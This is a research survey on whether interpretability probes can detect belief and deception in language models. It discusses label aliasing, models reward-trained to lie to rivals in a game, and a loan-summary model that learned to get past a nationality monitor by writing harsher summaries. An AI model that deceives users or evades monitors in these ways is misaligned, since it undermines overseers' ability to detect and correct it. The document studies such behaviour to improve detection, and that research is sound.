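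To tell these cases apart, one can suppose that the claim is false and work out whether the result could then have been different. The same experiment can test one claim but not another. Regnault's comparison could have shown that air thermometers disagree with each other, so it tested whether they are consistent. It could not have shown that air expands unevenly, because thermometers that share the same unevenness would still agree. Similarly, if ten deception probes fitted to samples of one labelled dataset disagree, the fitting is unstable. But if the labels follow rudeness instead of deception throughout the dataset, the ten probes can agree perfectly and all detect rudeness.

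## Deciding what state the probe is meant to read

To say that a probe has failed, a researcher needs a view of what it should have read, and researchers with different views can disagree about whether the same probe works. For example, ten probes that all detect rudeness are bad deception probes only because deception is something other than rudeness. Philosophers have proposed standards for two kinds of claim. The weaker is that part of a network represents a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. The stronger is that the model believes something.

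### When part of a network represents a property

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out conditions for the weaker claim. Harding splits the network at a chosen layer. The layers below it turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the layers above turn h(s) into an output. The network performs a task D, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations for those inputs represent a property Z if they meet three conditions:

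- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation for an input could, at least in principle, represent Z wrongly.

A probe's held-out score bears only on the information condition. Evidence of use requires an intervention on the activations.

The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain a network's failures. Harding imagines a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." In the example, a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has some internal state that normally tracks nouns and verbs but was wrong about this word. Suppose the explanation is correct and a probe for parts of speech outputs "verb" for "waltzes". The correct label is "noun", so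 the probe's answer is marked wrong on its held-out test, even though it read the model's state correctly.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition as Harding and a closely related requirement of use, but it leaves out the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representing and misrepresenting explain nothing on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. On Harding's account, a network could represent grammatical number for one task and fail to represent it for another, which is awkward for anyone who wants a general account of what the network represents. Even if the definition leaves out misrepresentation, the possibility that the network misrepresents matters when interpreting a probe, because without it every mismatch between probe and label has to count as a probe error.

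What counts as an error also depends on the concept of representation. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, describes one that does not allow misrepresentation and a stronger one that does. The stronger concept requires the theorist to assume either a task the system is supposed to perform or a format in which the rest of the system can use information. If the usable format is whatever a linear classifier can decode, even the best linear classifier will make some mistakes, and these may count as the system's own misrepresentations. On this view, the Othello network misrepresents the colour of many discs, although a linear probe can read almost perfectly whether each disc is "mine" or "theirs".

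Harding's conditions concern components of a network, not beliefs of the whole model. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. A direction in the activations could meet all three of Harding's conditions for the property "this sentence is true", and someone could still deny that the model believes anything.

### Four requirements for belief

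The usual way to measure a person's beliefs is to make honesty pay. Under one scheme, a person announces a probability x for some claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is q, the expected payment is

q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²)

The expected payment has derivative 2(q − x) with respect to x, so it is highest when x = q. Someone who is 70% confident expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents from announcing 1.

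Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this scheme fails for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They think a model's behaviour offers too little evidence of its beliefs, while its activations are fully open to inspection. They therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four requirements for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

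Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter must first assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify mistakes only later.

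Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. Someone who strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not, so a probe that outputs 0.9 for the first sentence and 0.6 for its negation is incoherent. Rewording a sentence should not change the reading, and the same method should work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author." A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

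Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. A direction that marks truth in sentences about numbers but falsehood in sentences about cities fails this requirement. Uniformity would allow a researcher to fit a probe on settled facts and apply it to questions whose answers nobody knows.

Use requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Such reliance is harder to test than the use of a grammatical property. If a researcher changes a network's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the network should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". Changing a belief allows no such simple prediction, because what a model writes also depends on its aims. True beliefs are as useful to a model that aims to mislead its user as to one that aims to inform, though the two will write different things.

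Herrmann and Levinstein treat their accuracy and use conditions as counterparts of Harding's information and use conditions. They consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to some sentence.

The requirements can conflict. A model that drew sensible conclusions from training text full of falsehoods would have many false beliefs, and a probe that read those beliefs perfectly would score badly on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it for ordinary models because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet should have picked up. Their reason is practical, and accuracy remains a poor guide wherever a model is likely to be wrong.

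Accuracy can also be tested only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two philosophers added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of one group's truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence can be tested more widely, but it rules out fewer alternatives, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" are also roughly coherent.

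A probe can be more coherent than the model it reads. If a model treats a claim as true in one wording and false in another, a probe built to give both wordings the same reading will hide the inconsistency. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that neither people nor models are perfectly coherent, but they don't say how incoherent the readings must be before they count as evidence that the model lacks beliefs rather than that its beliefs are muddled.

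Uniformity is the requirement that depends most on what the researcher needs. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model that tracks truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require any internal representation. If a probe works for cities but fails for numbers, the model may therefore lack a unified truth state, the researcher may have failed to find one, or belief may not need to be stored in one place.

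### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Much interpretability research identifies concepts. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The feature plausibly corresponds to a concept of the bridge, but it doesn't show what the model takes to be true of the bridge.

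The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that concepts are not enough to explain what a system is doing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". These are different propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false, or that can be carried out. An explanation also has to identify the system's attitude to the proposition. Suppose a model that manages traffic represents "the bridge is closed". If this is a belief, the model will send drivers another way. If it is a goal, the model may try to have the bridge closed. If it is a supposition, the model may only be working out what would happen if the bridge were closed.

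Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to identify a system's attitudes as well as their contents. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it runs. Existing probes cover a small part of this. In one method from 2024, separate probes detect names and countries in a text, and another detects which name the network has bound to which country. Together they output propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But these propositions show only what the network represents about the text. A probe for goals would need independent information about the network's goals, which Chalmers thinks is hard to obtain.

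The missing attitude matters for safety probes. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might mark what the model believes, or what it is supposing for a story. A direction that becomes active whenever deception is mentioned might represent the concept of deception, in which case it would also respond to a detective novel. Chalmers makes a similar point about a "sycophancy" feature that is active when a model flatters its user. The feature might represent the concept of sycophancy, but it might equally mark the behaviour in a model that lacks the concept.

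Chalmers divides theories of what gives a state its content into two broad families. One bases content on the information the state carries, meaning what normally causes it, and the other on the state's use, meaning what it causes. Probing relies on information and intervention relies on use. He reports that few philosophers expect either to be sufficient. Theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

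### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers are looking for belief in the wrong place. They describe the usual method as listing features that belief should have, finding an internal state that has them, and concluding that the state is a belief. Their main objection is that states other than belief have the same features.

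Their chief example is acceptance, a term from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A nurse who drops a sealed syringe may think it is almost certainly clean and still treat it as contaminated. Acceptances guide action, occur in every subject area and have to be fairly consistent with each other, so an internal state could satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by whether they respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, as beliefs do, or vary with what is at stake, as acceptances do.

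Beliefs may also be fragmented, so that a person believes one thing in one setting and something conflicting in another. Friedman and Duede think a classifier fitted to labelled sentences is too coarse to detect either possibility. They want researchers to begin by observing how models behave across conversations with different prompts, available tools and earlier exchanges. In one study they cite, researchers asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the issue, and the researchers could establish this without looking inside the models.

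They support their case with an analogy from neuroscience. Researchers had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrower ones. Applying narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that had not shown up in the earlier experiments.

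The fish example also suggests the best defence of internal methods. The researchers learned which signals to apply by observing behaviour, then found the mechanism by looking inside. A researcher can likewise vary the context and run a probe on each version. Suppose a user describes a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, once for a crossword and once before cooking it for dinner. If the evidence is the same but the probe's reading for "this mushroom is edible" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in the dinner version, the state responds to stakes, which suggests acceptance. If the reading changes only when the description changes, the state looks more like belief. Friedman and Duede are right that a single labelled dataset would not show this difference, but their argument counts against narrow tests, not against reading activations.

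Internal evidence also helps where behaviour is least informative. A model that wrongly thinks a mushroom is safe and a model that knows it is poisonous may both say it is safe. Friedman and Duede note that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading, and that tests may need to allow for models that behave differently when observed. They also expect some important results from interpretability research. But this reply doesn't answer their strongest point, which is that if a belief is partly defined by what it does across many situations, a snapshot of activations in one situation can't establish that a state is a belief.

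A stronger view is that belief simply is a pattern in behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single hidden number, representing how likely a model takes some yes-or-no state of the world to be, can predict the model's responses to many different prompts. If one number predicts them reasonably well, the model acts as if it has a belief; otherwise, its behaviour is not coherent enough for that. The response to any one prompt is only a measurement of the belief and may be a poor one. By this standard, a probe is valid if its output matches the number that predicts the behaviour, wherever in the network the probe reads from.

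### Commitments that form only when someone asks

Researchers often try to find out what a model believed by asking it afterwards. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the answer may reveal only what the model favours after reading the question. He calls the mistake of treating that answer as the model's earlier belief "deferred commitment".

His example is a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". This answer doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 at the start. Suppose the game is run many times with exactly the same text up to the final question. A fixed network computes the same activations from the same text, so the runs cannot differ at that point in which number, if any, the model has chosen. If one run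 then ends in 7 and another in 3, the difference arose when the program sampled the final answer.

Shkolnikov tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and ten numbered options. When he only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten options. When he wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. When he let the model sample a choice and placed it in the conversation, later answers matched it about 99% of the time, so the models could retain a choice once one existed.

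This changes how we should interpret an earlier experiment in which Luo and colleagues asked a model about its secret at different points in a game. The model's answers drifted, and the researchers took this to mean that its belief was changing. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice had been made, and almost none when the conversation contained a choice.

The "probe" in these experiments is a question put to the model, not a classifier fitted to activations. A classifier can avoid the problem because, in these models, later words cannot alter the activations of earlier ones. If it reads the activation at "DONE", nothing the user asks afterwards can affect the result. It may detect that the model already leans towards 7, but the leaning will be the same in every run. The problem returns if a researcher adds a question such as "Was that true?" and reads the activations at the end of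 it. The classifier's output then describes the model after the question, and the researcher needs evidence that the question changed nothing relevant before using that output as a reading of the earlier state.

The argument is strongest for arbitrary choices. A model's knowledge of a capital city need not differ between runs, so identical activations are not evidence that the model lacks it. Shkolnikov accepts that models may have belief-like states and cites work on activations as the kind of evidence that could distinguish such a state from a later report.

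### A model that says Sydney is Australia's capital

These views of belief lead to different verdicts on a probe. In an invented example, a user asks a model to play Barry, a confident tour guide who gets his facts wrong. In any new conversation, the model reliably names Canberra as Australia's capital. A researcher wants a probe to measure how strongly the model believes that Sydney is the capital.

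On one account, the model believes whatever knowledge it stored in training, regardless of what it is currently saying. On another, it believes whatever it currently treats as true when generating its next words. On a third, its belief is whatever best predicts its behaviour across many situations, including ones outside the game. The table shows what a valid probe should read on each account.

| Stage | What the model does | Stored knowledge | Commitment within the context | Pattern in behaviour |
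|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the game, names Canberra | low | low | low |
| 2 | As Barry, says Sydney is the capital | low | high | low |
| 3 | As Barry, sends a tourist to Sydney to see the national parliament | low | high | low |
| 4 | When the user pauses the game, names Canberra | low | low | low |
| 5 | After the game, books the user a hotel in Sydney for a visit to the national parliament | low | high | no clear value |

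On the behavioural account, the probe should give a low reading at stages 2 and 3, because the model would name Canberra as soon as the user paused the game. A system that believes the capital is Canberra and is playing a part would be expected to say "Sydney" as Barry. Stage 5 is different because nobody is asking for Barry any more. Suppose the researcher restarts the conversation from that point many times with different requests, and the model relies on Sydney in about half of them. If no single number predicts which half, the model has no definite belief on this account. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers similarly, as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

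Now suppose the researcher has two probes. From stage 1 to stage 5, the steady probe outputs 0.08, 0.10, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, and the role-following probe outputs 0.06, 0.91, 0.88, 0.09 and 0.90. With a cut-off at 0.5, they score as follows.

| Account of belief | Steady probe | Role-following probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Commitment within the context | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
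| Pattern in behaviour (stages 1 to 4) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

At stage 2, a reading of 0.10 is correct if belief is stored knowledge and wrong if belief is commitment within the context, even though the network, the activation and the probe are the same. The steady probe's perfect score is weak evidence by itself, because a broken probe that always outputs 0.08 would score just as well. The researcher would also have to show that the steady probe gives a high reading for "Canberra is the capital".

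A probe for stored knowledge may also miss knowledge that the model isn't using. Chalmers places inactive beliefs in a network's weights and active ones in its activations, and a probe reads only activations. A probe may find the fact about Canberra if the model retrieves it while writing Barry's lines, perhaps in order to get it wrong. Otherwise, the activations may contain no trace of the fact, although the model still has the knowledge.

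Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements don't decide between the accounts. At stage 2, accuracy favours a low reading because Sydney is not the capital, but use may favour a high one because Barry's travel advice depends on Sydney being the capital. The requirements also don't specify how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes up Chalmers's distinction between merely playing a role and having realised it, and one would expect that difference to show at stage 5.

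The researcher could also make Shkolnikov's mistake by adding "Is that really true?" after Barry says "Sydney" and reading the activations at the end of the question. The question may prompt the model to drop the role, which would move the conversation from stage 2 to stage 4. A low reading would then show what the model holds after being questioned, but not what it was treating as true when Barry spoke.

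### What evidence can settle

Several disagreements about Barry are factual. Researchers can look for information about Canberra in the activations while Barry is speaking, and change them to see whether his advice changes. They can raise the stakes without changing the evidence, or read the activations before and after a question. They can also test whether one number predicts the model's choices after the game. Someone who thinks the model believes the fact about Canberra throughout, because it always retrieves that fact, would have to give up that reason if the fact were absent.

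Suppose everyone accepted that the model has stored "Canberra", that Barry's advice depends on a temporary state that stands for "Sydney", and that the behaviour after the game is mixed. They could still disagree about which of these is the model's belief. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to the ordinary word "belief", and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. How much coherence is enough and how wide a range of situations a behavioural pattern must cover are also partly matters of definition.

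Some of these definitions still suit a given purpose better than others. A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it knows, so it needs a probe that stays low while Barry is talking. Someone who lets the model book travel needs a warning at stage 5 that the model is about to act on a false claim, and the steady probe would not give one. Evidence can also undermine a definition. If a researcher defines belief as one state that stores facts and guides every action, but experiments show that different states do these jobs, nothing in the network fits the definition.

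The researcher has to fix the definition, like the labels, before knowing the scores. Otherwise, the researcher can pick whichever account of belief gives the probe five correct readings out of five.

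## Labelling examples without assuming the answer

After defining belief or deception, researchers have to label which examples show it. They then train the probe on those labels and test it on held-out examples labelled the same way. If the labels rest on a mistaken assumption, a probe that reproduces the resulting errors will score higher than one that doesn't.

Linguistics offers a clean demonstration of how much labels matter, because linguists have several well-documented ways to label the same sentences.

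### Three schemes for semantic roles

In "John gave Mary a book", John gives, Mary receives and the book changes hands. Linguists call these semantic roles, but they disagree about how many roles there are and what defines them. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, trained probes on three rival schemes:

- PropBank numbers the roles. Arg0 is roughly the participant who acts and Arg1 the one acted upon, whatever the verb.
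- VerbNet puts verbs that behave alike grammatically into classes, and has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, that different verbs share.
- FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. Buying, for example, has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

One English corpus has labels from all three schemes for the same sentences, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych could keep the text and the network the same and change only the labels. The network was multilingual BERT, an early transformer from Google. Their probe received a weighted mix of the activations from every layer:

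mix = γ · Σₗ softmax(a)ₗ · hₗ

Here aₗ is a number the probe learns for layer l. The softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and γ rescales the total. A large weight means the probe relies on that layer. The probe learned separate weights for the verb and for the participant whose role it predicted.

The three English probes were about equally accurate, at 0.96 for PropBank, 0.94 for VerbNet and 0.92 for FrameNet, but at the verb they relied on different layers. The PropBank probe used the same layers as a probe for grammatical relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, which carry more information about which word it is. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that roles in VerbNet and FrameNet depend on the group the verb belongs to, so information about the verb's meaning helps the probe assign roles. At the participant, all three probes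 relied mostly on the layers that carry grammatical relations.

In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. The German labels use the same numbered roles as the English ones, but their makers derived them from FrameNet labels and kept the numbers consistent within each situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suspect that this derivation explains the difference between the languages, though they didn't test it, and the German corpus is less than a quarter the size of the English one. If they are right, probes can point to different layers even when their datasets nominally use the same labelling scheme.

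The layer at which BERT appears to represent who did what to whom therefore depends partly on which of the three schemes is used, even if none of them is wrong.

### Two schemes for syntax

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison for sentence structure. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which every word except the topmost attaches to another word, called its head. For "The dog has chased the cat from the room", a scheme called Universal Dependencies (UD) puts "chased" at the top, attaches "room" to "chased", and attaches "from" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) puts "has" at the top, attaches "from" to "chased", and attaches "room" to "from". UD links content words directly, which makes languages easier to compare, while SUD gives grammatical words such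 as "has" and "from" a larger role so that differences between languages show up.

The probe learns a matrix B that makes ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² as close as possible to the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. It learns a second matrix to estimate each word's depth below the top. An algorithm then assembles a tree from the estimated distances and depths, and the score is the percentage of words that the tree attaches to the right head.

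Kulmizev and colleagues fitted the probe to BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. With BERT, it recovered UD trees better than SUD trees by 3 points at the seventh layer and by 4 points when it used a mix of all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, the difference exceeded 10 points at the best layers. In Basque, it recovered SUD trees somewhat better, and in Finnish, Korean and Turkish neither type was clearly better.

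The researchers tested whether the gap between the probes arises because SUD trees are harder to learn. They trained full parsers, which adjust BERT itself. These attached 89.9% of words correctly with UD and 89.6% with SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the probes also stayed almost the same when the researchers cut every dataset to the size of the smallest.

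But SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 against 4.2 for UD, and UD's lead was larger in languages where SUD added more height (a correlation of 0.82). The network may organise sentences more as UD does, as Kulmizev and colleagues suggest. This kind of probe, which has to turn steps in a tree into geometric distances, may also work poorly on tall trees. The 4-point difference comes from the network, the scheme and the probe together.

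These studies could detect the influence of the labels because the same sentences had labels from more than one scheme. Datasets for truth and deception usually come with only one set of labels, so researchers can't see how the result would change under a different set.

### Why a held-out test can miss the difference

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a yes-or-no property A, but the probe might be reading a different property B. Let d be the fraction of test examples on which A and B differ. A probe that reads B perfectly will match the label for A whenever the two properties agree, so

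accuracy against A = 1 − d

If d is 0.02, this probe scores 98% while detecting the wrong property. A probe that detects A but makes mistakes on 3% of examples scores 97%, so a researcher who goes by the scores will choose the wrong probe.

The same reasoning applies to probes that read neither property perfectly. Let s be a probe's accuracy against A on just those examples where A and B differ. Exactly one of the two labels matches the probe's output on each of them, so its accuracy against B there is 1 − s. On all the other examples the labels are the same. Therefore

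accuracy against A − accuracy against B = d·s − d·(1 − s) = d(2s − 1)

The labels for properties A and B differ on a fraction d of the examples. In a test of 500 examples with d = 0.02, only ten can show which property the probe reads. If d is 0, the two sets of labels are identical, so any probe is equally accurate for A and B. Other measures, such as AUROC, are also equal, because they depend only on the probe's outputs and the labels.

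Researchers fit a probe by minimising a penalty that depends only on the activations and the labels. If states A and B give every example the same label, fitting a probe for A is therefore the same calculation as fitting one for B. A high score supports the claim that the probe reads A, B or something else that follows the same labels, but gives no reason to choose among them.

### A game where truth and obedience have the same labels

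*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, preprint, September 2026) shows how this can mislead someone testing for deception. In the experiment, a model plays a simple game. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. To play well, the model has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes every round, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

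Each round has four labels. The table shows them for a secret bit of 1 and this code.

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the bit that the rules tell the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the bit that the model reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

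Because the code keeps changing, the letter does not consistently correspond to the prescribed answer. Truth and the prescribed answer, however, are opposite in every rival round and identical in every ally round, where d = 0. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". Someone who wants a truth probe might still reasonably fit it on ally rounds, since the model is supposed to be honest there.

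A probe fitted on ally rounds with truth labels is therefore the same probe as one fitted with prescribed-answer labels. To score it on rival rounds, take one round where the secret bit is 1 and another where it is 0. If the probe gives the higher score to the round with bit 1, it has ranked the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer. If it gives that round the lower score, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half a success for each. Every pair thus adds exactly one success to the two counts combined, so

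AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Jayabahu trained it by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs and therefore, by the equation above, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. But someone who believed the probe's name would probably conclude from the first figure that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

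Jayabahu then fitted another probe on ally and rival rounds together, using truth labels. Its AUROC on the same held-out activations was 1.000 in all three runs, so the secret bit could still be decoded. Reversing the ally probe would also have ranked the rival rounds correctly, but the new probe was not a reversed copy, which would have had a cosine similarity of −1 with the ally probe's direction. In four of the reward-trained models, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.59. Jayabahu did not keep the new probe's held-out scores on ally rounds, so the results don't establish how well it works on both kinds of round.

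The comparison covered several models. All the scores below are for truth in rival rounds at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally rounds | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
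| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models each gave every rival the same answer whatever the secret bit was, so their answers were false about half the time without any hesitant attempt to deceive. Their ally probes followed the truth fairly well. The argument from the labels shows that ally rounds can't determine what the probe reads, but we can't use it to predict which property a particular probe will follow on rival rounds.

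### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models also have to decide whether to fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tried 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally rounds under a reference wording and used it unchanged on the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on ally rounds for each of those 14 wordings.

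The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone might suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. The gap was largest for the most forceful wording, where both probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the rival rounds and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rounds. We therefore could not tell from a perfect held-out score whether a truth probe was almost perfect or almost perfectly reversed on the rival rounds.

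Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. Probes fitted on rounds where the prompt states the bit scored as low as 0.282 on rounds where the model had to work it out, while probes refitted on those rounds reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results, because changes in the activations can make a frozen probe fail, and a refitted probe can differ because the fit has changed.

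Differences in behaviour can mislead in a similar way. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ally probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to deceive. The instructed model also lied less reliably, giving false answers to only 74% of rivals, so the gap may have reflected this difference in behaviour rather than the difference between learning to deceive and being told to. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of identically behaving models from other families, both models in every pair scored 0.000.

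### What the game leaves open

The successful probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The game is also very simple. Each answer is one letter and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt. Another version partly addresses this. Instead of stating the bit, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues, for example 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q". In Gemma-2-9B, the probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. That delay is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models Jayabahu tested reliably deceived rivals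 in this version, so it doesn't repeat the main result.

The experiment also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. When Jayabahu added this direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Other researchers had already reported deception probes that scored below chance, with an average AUROC of 0.376 in one study of reward-trained models. Jayabahu does not claim that aliased labels caused those failures. The narrower conclusion that a score below 0.5 is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth seems well supported.

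### Being told to deceive and actually lying

In the game, the experimenter sets the secret bit and can check every answer. Ordinary conversations have no such record, so researchers need another source of labels for deception. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model paired instructions to be honest or deceptive and labelled each example by its instruction. They inserted a random true fact as the model's response and fitted a probe to distinguish the two instructions. The probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on separate tests of strategic deception.

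The inserted responses contain no lies, so the labels record what someone told the model to do. If the model writes its own answers instead, its behaviour determines how closely "told to deceive" matches "lied". Let h be its lying rate under the honest instruction and q its lying rate under the deceptive one. The labels agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common,

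agreement = ½[(1 − h) + q]

This assumes that each answer is either a lie or not, and that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie in every example. Suppose there are 100 examples with each instruction, and the model lies in 5 of those with the honest instruction and 60 of those with the deceptive one.

| Instruction | Lied | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 5 | 95 |
| Deceive | 60 | 40 |

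The labels agree on 95 + 60 = 155 of the 200 examples, or 77.5%. A probe that perfectly detects the instruction to lie, and nothing else, would be 77.5% accurate as a lie detector, with an AUROC of 0.81. It would misclassify the other 45 examples, flagging the 40 cases where the model disobeyed by telling the truth and missing the 5 unprompted lies.

When a model follows instructions more reliably, the labels look cleaner, but it is harder to separate being told to lie from actually lying. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the standard deceptive one, so instruction and behaviour agreed 100% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so they agreed 78.5% of the time. To expect at least 25 examples where the two labels differ, a researcher needs 100 examples if agreement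 is 75% and 2,500 if it is 99%, while no number is enough if it is 100%.

Jayabahu also inserted responses that did not mention the secret bit, so no example contained a lie. A probe could still tell the two instructions apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test reused rounds from training, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when the rounds and wordings were new. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that their probe partly detected whether a scenario was related to deception.

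One possible defence of these labels relies on a theory of how instructions produce intentions. The defence is that the probe's target is the intention to deceive, and that a model told to deceive has that intention, so no lie has to appear in the data. A high score from a probe fitted to those same labels can't support the theory.

### Whether an example shows deception

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on that 2025 probe, later co-wrote a detailed criticism of the whole approach. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They identify three difficulties.

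Behaviour can mislead without being aimed at anyone's beliefs. A stick insect fools predators through the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the difference, a researcher has to vary what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside may be trying to convince its owner that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit becomes the better explanation.

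The difference is harder to see in one of their examples from AI research. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor or acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people, and the summaries would be the same in both cases.

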